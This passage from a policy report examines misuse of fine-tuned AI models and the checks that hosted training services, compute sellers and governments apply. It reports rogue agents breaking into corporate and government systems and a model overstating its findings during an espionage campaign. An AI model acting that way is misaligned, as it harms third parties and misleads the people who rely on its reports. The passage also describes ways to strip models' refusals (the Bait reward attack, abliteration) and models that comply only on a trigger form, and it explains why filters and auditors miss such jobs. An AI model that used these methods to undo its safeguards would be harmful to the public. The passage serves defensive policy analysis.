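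Many people have lawful reasons to want such models. Security testers break into their clients' systems with permission, and a model that refuses to write an exploit is of limited use to them. The SaferAI researchers couldn't finish their cyber test because Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine". Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

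Models without refusals are also sold commercially. In late summer 2026 a start-up called Abliteration began selling access to one, a version of GLM-5.3, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company offers it for security work and testing other AI agents, but still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

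Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, concedes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he is concerned that everyone else can now get an altered model without any effort. Ready-made altered models provide one of the five links to people who couldn't have altered a model themselves, and they save time for those who could. Nobody has shown how many downloads go to each group, or to security testers.

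### The recorded cases mostly involve ordinary commercial models

Altered models don't feature heavily in the known cases, which suggests that the difficulty of training a model isn't what holds criminals back. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers prompted a commercial model that still had its refusals and lied about the purpose of the work, without retraining anything.

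Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per target. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes overstated its findings and reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output. They could probably do this because they were already skilled, so the case is better evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it makes amateurs capable.

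Terrorism cases follow a similar pattern. Police in Las Vegas said that the man who blew up a truck outside a hotel there in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports interviews with former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who told her they had begun using AI years earlier. She also describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. These cases fit the argument of an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), which urges AI companies to give conventional attacks the same weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

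Many security specialists have also been unimpressed by criminals' use of AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together fifty experts from universities, industry and government, who broadly agreed that attackers' use of it had been "incremental, not transformative". Stolen passwords and fraudulent emails still worked, so criminals had little reason to change. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said in June that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks was poor, and that criminals' skill with these tools "has not caught up with the desire". Both judgements predate GLM-5.3.

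This evidence deserves a lot of weight, but it is skewed toward misuse that AI companies can observe. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its servers. Nobody monitors a model that runs on a criminal's own computer, and the victim of a fraudulent email usually cannot tell which model wrote it. Cases involving altered models would therefore be under-reported even if they were common.

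Attackers also had good reason to prefer commercial models in 2025, because those models were much better. That reason has since weakened. Russian-speaking hackers were discussing GLM-5.2 within days of its release, according to the same Axios report, and in August the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But running an open agent doesn't require training one. So far, a capable model and a skilled operator seem to have mattered more than the ability to fine-tune.

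### Which obstacles remain

No determined group has yet used a compliant and competent model to carry out a disastrous attack. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues published in October 2026, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first such attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

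Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the study counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. He expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This prediction rules out little besides well-guarded closed models, but it identifies weak safeguards at some commercial services as a risk alongside open release.

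The threshold also leaves out the harms that users' own training has contributed to most. Sexual deepfakes have hurt a great many women, but no single incident has killed 50 people. A persuasion campaign might never cause damage that anyone could measure in money. A government that monitored only for major events would miss both kinds of harm.

What an operator still needs, once they have a model that is willing and able, varies a good deal between harms:

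| Harm | What the operator still needs | What the studies above measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Photographs and somewhere to post the images | Files available and downloads |
| Political persuasion | People willing to keep talking to a chatbot | Changes of opinion among paid participants |
| Hacking | A vulnerable target, time undetected, a way to profit | Exploits built by the model in test systems |
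| Chemical or biological attack | Materials, laboratory skill, a means of delivery | Models' test scores and predicted toxicity |

The obstacles seem to be shrinking fastest for hacking. Pazzanese notes that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems during 2026. These were rogue agents, so the incidents count as accidents, but they show that current agents can get into real networks as well as test ones. A cyberattack could also cause more than a billion dollars in damage without any laboratory work. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did far more damage than that without AI. People are protected partly because most criminals want to be paid and gain nothing from permanently wrecking a hospital's computers.

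For chemical and biological attacks, the remaining obstacles are mostly physical, and a model's test scores reveal little about them. A model could still help by explaining why a laboratory procedure failed, something a novice would otherwise learn slowly from a teacher. How much this helps is unclear. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier well before it transforms attacks themselves.

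The most important question about fine-tuning, how much removing a model's refusals adds to what people can do, has the least evidence. Researchers have measured how often altered models comply and how well unaltered ones perform, but none of the studies described here compared people using an altered model with people using the same model with its refusals intact. Researchers could run such a trial on a harmless stand-in task that the original model declines. The difference between the two groups' results would be the uplift from removing the refusals, separate from the uplift from the model itself. For a model like GLM-5.2, which refused nothing in SaferAI's test, that difference might be close to zero, and all the uplift would then result from the developer's decision to release it in that state.

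## Checks on hosted training services

A company that hosts model training for customers runs every job on its own machines, so it can screen the customer's data, limit the available training methods, inspect the reward, test the finished model and monitor how the customer uses it. How much the company learns from each check depends on how much of the job the customer runs.

### Following a job through the service

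Data screening is the oldest of these checks. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it screened customers' training data with its ordinary content filter and a second filter built on GPT-4, CIO Dive reported. A filter can spot an example that is harmful by itself, but it works much less well when every example looks innocent and the harm comes from what the whole set teaches. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, and a filter flagged nothing in it.

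A provider can also restrict what customers train and how. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a user's account of OpenAI's reinforcement learning service in 2025, lists several limits. Customers could train only one model, o4-mini, and could start four jobs a day by default. The model had to give a single answer to each prompt, so customers couldn't train it through a conversation. A provider learns nothing about a customer's purpose from such limits. The single-answer limit kept both fraudsters and clinics from training a phone agent through practice calls.

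Tinker limits customers to low-rank adaptation, which gives honest customers some protection against accidentally training away a model's refusals. An attack on Tinker in 2026 showed that this limit doesn't stop someone from removing refusals deliberately.

A provider can inspect a reward when it runs the scoring itself. OpenAI's customers designed their own rewards, but the scoring ran on OpenAI's machines. A customer could give written instructions to an OpenAI judge model or supply a program, which ran in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI could therefore read exactly what the customer was rewarding. But a rule doesn't always reveal its purpose, since a charity and a fraudster could both give an agent one point for every stranger who agrees to make a payment.

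When training ends, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from use and tells the customer which categories failed. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, models trained on example answers face the same kind of test. These tests are a good way to catch a model that has lost its refusals by accident, since the customer isn't trying to hide anything. A deliberately altered model can pass if it behaves badly only in situations the tests don't cover.

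The checks also delay honest customers. The 2025 user ran about the smallest reinforcement learning job possible, with 20 prompts, and it took two hours. The training should have taken around 20 minutes. Startup, data validation and the final policy tests took up much of the remaining time.

Monitoring can catch what the earlier checks miss, because the provider sees the requests that the customer makes. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign of 2025 this way, although the attackers had not trained anything. But monitoring starts only once the model is in use, so some harm may already have happened. It also works only while the customer uses the provider's machines, and Tinker's customers can download their trained weights and run them elsewhere.

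### When the customer runs the reward

On Tinker, a customer who trains a model with a reward scores its answers with their own program and uploads no example answers, so there are no harmful answers to filter before the job starts. The model writes any harmful answers during training, and at first it refuses most harmful requests.

The provider also receives only the scores, not the rule that produces them, so a high score could reward either politeness or compliance with a criminal request.

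A provider could still scan the prompts and answers that pass through its machines, which would probably catch careless attackers. But scanning could miss some attacks and flag legitimate training. Russinovich and colleagues removed most refusals by training a model on one fairly mild request, which might not stand out among thousands of others. Alarming requests don't prove bad intent either, because a company that wants its model to refuse more reliably would train on the same requests and change only which answers get high scores.

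### The Bait attack

In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on Tinker. They supplied harmful requests and a reward that gave higher scores to more harmful answers, and Tinker did the training. They report that such an attack can completely undo a model's safety training for as little as $20.

A judge model scored the harmfulness of answers from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B before and after the attack. The score rose from 5.34 to 53.00 on BeaverTails, which had also supplied the training requests, and from 0.25 to 79.20 on HarmBench, a separate test. The HarmBench increase matters more because it shows that the effect spread well beyond the requests used in training. The model's written reasoning, which had led to refusals before the attack, now laid out how to comply, even though the reward had scored only the final answers.

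The evidence about what the altered models could do is thinner. Before the training, GPT-OSS-20B refused to help with a type of software attack that didn't appear in the training data. Afterwards, it gave a fairly generic answer. Another model, Inkling-Small, did better when the researchers connected it to a coding tool. It produced attack code for a Linux flaw known since 2022, relying on a public program for part of the work. The researchers don't report testing the code on a running system. The experiment is strong evidence that customers could remove refusals through a commercial service, but much weaker evidence that the altered models would help a criminal who could already download a compliant model for free.

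### Testing the reward with known harmful answers

The same paper proposes a defence, also called Bait. A provider that can't read the customer's reward can still find out what it favours by giving it something to score:

1. The customer's model writes 24 answers to a prompt, and the provider replaces six of them with answers from a second model, which it has deliberately trained to be harmful. These six are the probes.
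2. The provider sends all 24 to the customer for scoring without marking the probes.
3. It calculates the difference between the two groups' average rewards:

*δ* = mean reward of the probes − mean reward of the other answers

4. If *δ* is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of every reward before it trains the model. If *δ* is negative, it uses the rewards as they are. Either way, the model doesn't train on the probes.

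Suppose a customer rewards harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The six probes average 8 and the model's own 18 answers average 1.5, so *δ* is 6.5. The provider reverses the rewards, so training makes the model's most compliant answers less likely. Suppose instead that a clinic gives one point for each completed booking. The probes come from a model that never learned to book appointments, so they all score 0. Half of the model's own answers succeed, so *δ* is −0.5 and the clinic's training goes ahead normally.

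Huang and colleagues had to test this on their own system, because only Tinker's operator could insert the probes. They simulated a customer who mixes an attack into ordinary work by drawing one prompt in five from a collection of harmful prompts and the rest from a harmless agent task.

| Harmless task | Harmfulness without the defence | Harmfulness with it | Task accuracy without the defence | Task accuracy with it |
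|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with playing cards | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Household chores in a text game | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |
| **Average** | **49.7** | **14.5** | **68.0%** | **68.6%** |

The defence reduced harmfulness by about 70% on average, and the models learned their harmless tasks about as well as before. In the card task, it kept harmfulness at its level before any training. The shopping result is less certain because its three runs varied a lot, with a margin of 14 points either side of the average of 22.0.

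These figures have two limitations. The models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in a separate comparison the attack had less effect on larger models, so the defence had less to prevent. The same judge model also supplied both the attacker's reward and the final harmfulness score. Part of the rise in that score without the defence may therefore come from models learning to get high scores from that judge, in which case the defence had somewhat less real harm to prevent than the table suggests.

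The defence is better suited to correcting training scores than to identifying malicious customers. Early in training, it wrongly flagged up to 75% of the groups of answers to harmless tasks. A provider that suspended customers on this signal would suspend most of the honest ones in their first hour. The false alarms occur because a model that can't yet do its task scores 0 on every answer, as the probes do, which makes *δ* exactly zero and triggers the alarm. They did little damage when the defence only reversed the scores, because reversing zeros leaves them unchanged and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from identical scores anyway.

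The defence took 3.8% more computing time and about 47% more memory, mostly because the provider has to keep the harmful model running alongside the customer's. These increases are modest, but the provider would also have to guard a model it has deliberately made dangerous.

A bigger limitation is that the probes contain openly harmful answers, so they detect only rewards that favour such answers. This protects a model's refusals, but someone training a sales agent to deceive pensioners might use a reward that counts completed payments. That reward would probably give the probes low scores, so the training would continue.

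### How much the mathematics guarantees

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the defence can miss a harmful reward:

*P*(miss) ≤ 2 exp(−*nβ*² / 2*C*²)

Here *n* is the number of probes or the number of other answers, whichever is smaller, *β* is the expected value of *δ* under a harmful reward, and *C* is the highest possible reward. They don't give a value for *β*, but their probes mostly scored between 6 and 10 and the other answers between 0 and 2, so 6.5 is a reasonable assumption. With six probes among 24 answers and rewards from 0 to 10,

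2 exp(−6 × 6.5² / (2 × 10²)) = 2 exp(−1.27) ≈ 0.56

The guarantee therefore allows the defence to miss up to about 56% of harmful groups, more than the 50% that random guessing would miss. Using 12 probes would lower this limit to about 16%. With a single probe, the limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

In the experiments, the defence missed fewer than 10% of harmful groups, and a single probe kept harmfulness about as low as six did. The formula is loose because it has to hold for any pattern of rewards with that average gap, including very erratic ones. So the case for the defence depends on the experiments, which cover only the attacks the researchers tried. When they simulated an attacker who knew about the defence, the defence missed more harmful groups, but the trained model did not become much more harmful.

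### Auditing the whole job

Another approach is to have an AI agent investigate each training job before the customer can use the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini built such an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4 (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, 2025). They did not use the stronger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material. The auditor can read the training examples, question both the original and the trained model, run code, and test the trained model with a standard set of 330 harmful requests. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

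The auditor examined eight models trained with known attacks and five trained on harmless data, auditing each 20 times. All 13 had been trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the eight harmful ones had evaded the existing defences. With the alarm set at a risk score of 9, the auditor flagged the harmful models in 56.2% of their audits and the harmless ones in 1% of theirs.

That is far better than the simpler checks at the same false-alarm rate. The standard set of harmful requests alone detected 19.4%, and reading the data alone detected 23.1%. Some of the harmful models refused ordinary harmful requests and complied only when a request used a form their owner knew. The auditor could read the examples, guess the owner's plan, and then question the model using that form.

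The false-alarm rate is the less reliable of the two figures. The one per cent comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five harmless models. A real service has thousands of customers with varied data, and its rate could easily be several times higher.

It isn't always clear what should count as a false alarm, either. One of the harmless models, trained on Kashmiri text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent, so the auditor had some reason to give it a high score. A provider that wants to catch malicious customers would call the score a mistake, but one that wants to keep unsafe models out of use might not.

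Repeating the audit catches more harmful jobs. Egler and colleagues had a senior auditor review ten separate audits of the same job, all limited to reading the data and questioning the models. The senior auditor detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one auditor with the same tools. But the provider has to pay for at least ten investigations per job.

All the audited models had learned from example answers. In a reward job on Tinker, the auditor could see neither example answers nor the scoring rule. When it could only question the models, it detected 1.4% of harmful jobs at the 1% false-alarm rate, so it would probably do considerably worse on reward jobs than on jobs where it could read the answers. Using a current model as the auditor instead of Sonnet 4 might make up some of the difference.

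### Looking for a few bad jobs among many

Malicious customers are probably rare, and this makes any alarm harder to use. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. Its auditor detects 60% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The provider gets

100 × 0.60 = 60 true alerts

99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false alerts

Only about one alert in 18 is correct, and 40 malicious jobs get through unnoticed.

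The number of jobs is realistic, since OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* reports that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models in roughly the first eight months of the company's self-serve platform. No provider has published a real number of malicious jobs, so that figure is invented. If it were ten instead of 100, there would be about 167 false alerts for every correct one.

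A provider that blocked every flagged job would turn away 999 honest jobs to stop 60 malicious ones. Human review is more sensible, provided that the reviewers can tell a malicious job from one that is merely unusual. At half an hour per alert, it would take about 530 hours, which a large company could manage. Reducing false alarms would help the reviewers more than improving detection. If the auditor detected 90% of malicious jobs, only 8% of its alerts would be correct, but if it instead wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest jobs, the share would rise to 38%.

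Detection rates also apply to a single attempt, and a customer may try more than once. A malicious job has a 40% chance of escaping this auditor. If a customer could return under a new name after each failure, and the chances were independent, the probability of getting through at least once in three attempts would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Detection is therefore much more useful when the provider can recognise the same person on the next attempt.

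### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI, which had applied most of these checks, is phasing out its fine-tuning service. It says it stopped accepting jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with it. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Customers can use a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that date is 14 January 2027, so a model trained on the last possible day would normally be usable for about a week, though OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Reinforcement fine-tuning had an earlier end date because OpenAI offered it only on o4-mini, which it scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026.

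Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats", that prompting had become cheaper and faster than training, and that fewer uses now needed fine-tuning. Laurie Voss of the AI company Arize described a similar shift in the wider market, where a few specialised companies are training models more than ever but most developers now improve the prompts and tools around a model instead of the model itself.

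After the closure, some customers will probably move to other companies for training, and those companies' checks may be stricter or looser than OpenAI's were.

### What other providers offer and forbid

According to Sawers, when OpenAI announced the closure, Google still let business customers fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon offered the same for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Microsoft expanded its service in April 2026, making reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini available from more than 13 data-centre regions at lower prices and letting customers use GPT-4.1 models as judges (Microsoft, 2026). These are closed models, so the provider keeps the weights and can go on monitoring the models.

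Tinker is the harder case because customers run the reward function themselves and can download the trained weights, so much depends on its contract. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, allow use only for lawful purposes and forbid customers to train a model that breaks the law. They also forbid fraud, impersonation, spam, malicious code, uses that promote violence or hatred, and anything else the company considers harmful or objectionable.

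The rules on acceptable use don't specifically mention removing a model's refusals. This leaves room for a security tester to do so for lawful work, but the clause about harmful uses lets the company object to almost anyone else doing it. Customers must also follow the licence of the open-weight model they train.

Some of the restrictions affect ordinary customers more than criminals. The terms prohibit uploading health or financial information, for example, so the clinic with the booking agent would have to remove patients' details from its old conversations before training on them. A fraudster training on invented conversations wouldn't need to do this.

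The terms give the company the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, by automated or manual review, so it isn't committed to inspecting any particular job. It can suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules or creating a security risk. It accepts no responsibility for the models customers create, and the customer is responsible for the data.

Suspension also works best against customers who still need the service. It would stop a fraudster halfway through training, or one who planned to keep retraining an agent as victims learned to recognise it. Someone who had already downloaded a finished model would lose the account but could keep using the model.

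## Verifying who the customer is

The auditor in the earlier example misses 40% of malicious jobs. If malicious customers could return under new names for up to three attempts each, 78 out of 100 would get a job past it. A provider that recognises the people it has already caught can limit most of them to one attempt. If all of them were limited to one, 40 would succeed, and if one in five had two spare false identities, about 48 would.

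Those numbers are invented, but they show why many people want AI companies to run know-your-customer checks. In these checks, a company verifies who a customer is, and sometimes why they want a service, before or while giving them access.

### The banking model

Banks developed these checks to keep criminals from moving money anonymously. Suppose a baker opens a business account. She shows her passport and the company's registration, and the bank finds out who ultimately owns the company. It then assesses the risk, which is low for a bakery in one town and higher for a firm that moves large sums between countries. After that it monitors the account for anything a bakery wouldn't normally do. If hundreds of thousands of dollars start arriving from strangers abroad, the bank reports this to the authorities.

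Checking a passport is only the first step when a bank verifies a customer. The bank also needs a risk assessment to know what to expect from the account, and monitoring to notice if a customer who runs a bakery starts doing something else. An AI company that only collects identity documents has copied the easiest step and left out risk assessment and monitoring.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed extending banks' know-your-customer checks to companies that rent out computing power. Model providers and hosted training services could run similar checks, but each kind of company sees different information.

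| Step | Model provider | Hosted training service | Seller of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | The person's ID or the company's registration | The same, and who will receive the trained weights | The company and its owners |
| Assess risk | Why the customer needs restricted abilities | What the trained model is for | Whether the amount of computing power suits the customer's business |
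| Monitor | Requests and answers | Training material, and the finished model while it stays on the service | Hours of chip use, but usually not what the chips are doing |
| Report | Apparent attempts at a crime | Jobs that seem designed for a crime | Customers who match a risk profile set by the government |

Model providers see the most because the misuse happens on their machines. Sellers of computing power see the least about each customer, but they can reach people who rent a processor to run or retrain an open-weight model and never deal with a model provider. A training service sits in between and can combine identity checks with technical screening of the jobs.

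### Rules for sellers of computing power

Egan and Heim pointed out that US cloud companies had no obligation in 2023 to verify who was renting their AI chips. The two wanted the government to set a threshold of total computing operations above which a provider would have to identify the customer, keep records, look for fraud and report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could estimate the operations without inspecting anybody's work.

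They argued against a complete ban on Chinese customers using American cloud services. The US loses control of a chip once it leaves the country, but a cloud provider can see how much rented capacity a customer uses and switch it off at any time. They expected a complete ban to push those customers towards suppliers that the US government couldn't observe.

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that, according to the National Law Review, would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, let the department restrict access for certain foreigners or countries, and made providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty to report would have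 applied to providers that deliberately avoided finding out about such training, as well as those that knew about it.

The identification requirement matters more here than the reporting requirement because it wasn't limited to customers training large models. A foreign fraudster renting a single processor would have had to give a name. Although the programme was aimed at foreign customers, providers would have had to ask every customer for some information to find out who was foreign.

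However, this rule never took effect as proposed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rule also relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which created the duty to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

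A related gap is that customers can rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. Since 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had held that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent time on one. A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would extend export controls to remote access. It passed the House on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Crowell & Moring, 2026). It was still a bill in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it and its Senate companion.

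The Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of the gap without waiting for the Senate. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. The rule is an interim final rule, meaning that it applies while the bureau takes comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

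"Significant" means above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100, the data-centre processor used in PostTrainBench, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

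This rule imposes the strongest customer check on computing power now in force in the United States, but it has little to do with the misuse of fine-tuned agents because it concerns which country a company belongs to. It doesn't cover a fraudster in Ohio who rents one processor, or a small criminal group in a restricted country. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which nobody had enforced, and so removes an export-control category covering the weights of some AI models.

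### Why a computing threshold misses fine-tuning

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 consists of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how the weights should change. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations

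Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers uses the same number. That threshold is about 20 million times what the fine-tuning job uses. One H100 running at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second would finish the job in a little over three hours, for $8 to $10 in rent.

That is also a fairly large job compared with the attacks described earlier, some of which needed only ten examples or a single request. The clinic's booking agent, with its 10,000 practice conversations, needs about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, assuming two operations per parameter to read or write each token. Even fine-tuning the much larger Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 100 million tokens would take at most 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, still about 60,000 times too few.

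A government could lower the threshold to 10<sup>18</sup> operations to cover the clinic, but that would also cover nearly everyone else who trains a model. The number of operations measures how much training someone does, not its purpose, and harmful fine-tuning needs no more operations than harmless fine-tuning. Egan and Heim were trying to identify developers of the most powerful models and deliberately wanted to leave smaller customers alone, so it would be unfair to blame them for this.

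The European Union has a similar problem with its AI Act, which puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

Suppose the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which is typical for recent models of that size. That training would have taken 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, about 50,000 times what the fine-tuning job took. Because the model's size doesn't change, the person fine-tuning it would have to use over 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original number, to become its provider. If they can't find out or estimate how much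 computing the original took, the cutoff under the guidelines is instead a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10<sup>23</sup> operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The fine-tuning job would still be about 7,000 times too small.

So someone who strips a model's refusals with a small fine-tuning job would not normally become its provider under this test, which means the test provides no way of finding the people who make such models. The test is still sensible for most purposes, because a clinic shouldn't have to write the documentation for a model it has slightly adjusted. Other laws also still apply to what the person does with the model. Fraud, for example, is illegal regardless of how much computation it involves.

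A check could instead depend on what the model can do, regardless of how much computing the customer uses. A customer who wanted only a weak model would need no verification, while one who wanted help writing exploits would need a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic now do something like this for hacking.

### Vetted access to hacking abilities

Anthropic and OpenAI both let any customer use their models for everyday security work, such as reviewing their own code for flaws. Requests closer to an attack may be refused or filtered, but professionals who need that kind of help can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two.

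| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, for work such as malware analysis |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real |
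| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval on top of Daybreak Red.

Customers must supply more evidence for higher tiers of access. An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense Access must provide a passport or similar document and describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. To get Red Team Access, a small penetration-testing firm with none of the industry's usual accreditations needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or report.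 It must also attest to background checks on its staff and to controls on their devices and accounts. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

These requirements resemble the bank's second step more than its first. Someone with a stolen passport might pass an identity check, but would still need a year of trading and a satisfied client to meet them.

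Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and its restrictions on biology still apply. OpenAI's reduced refusals are off until the customer switches them on. Both companies forbid approved customers from passing access on to their own clients without separate permission, because those clients haven't been verified.

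Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and by default people review alerts from its automatic systems. It makes an exception for some organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models. Approval for Daybreak doesn't by itself exempt an OpenAI customer from data retention either. Accepting more monitoring in exchange for fewer refusals is an odd bargain for the customer, but a reasonable one.

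It's hard to judge how much misuse this prevents. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect the measures to stop all misuse and relies on them together with its other safeguards. The programmes also give defenders a head start, which is useful even if vetting catches no one. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company's first vetted programme, Project Glasswing, gave a small group of organisations time to fix flaws before similar models became widely available. That time helps even if every attacker eventually gets a comparable model, provided the defenders use it.

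### The June 2026 order

Anthropic's programmes check what applicants do, but in June 2026 the US government imposed a much cruder test based on nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company was ordered to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. The company responded by switching both models off for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

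Anthropic believed the government was concerned that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without it. It said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

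Anthropic cut off all users because it had no quick way to comply more selectively. Even companies that check identity would struggle with an order like this one. A driving licence, which Anthropic accepts for its cyber programme, shows a person's name but usually not their citizenship. Verifying a business confirms that it exists but doesn't establish its employees' citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality.

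The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal can use a way around a model's safeguards as easily as a foreign one, and most foreign users had no interest in hacking anybody. Security firms lost tools they were using for defence, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described widespread frustration among them. The episode was not a fair test of identity checks, because the government demanded one overnight from a company that hadn't built it. Access returned first for organisations that the government had individually approved, which is closer to the banks' approach than a ban on foreigners is.

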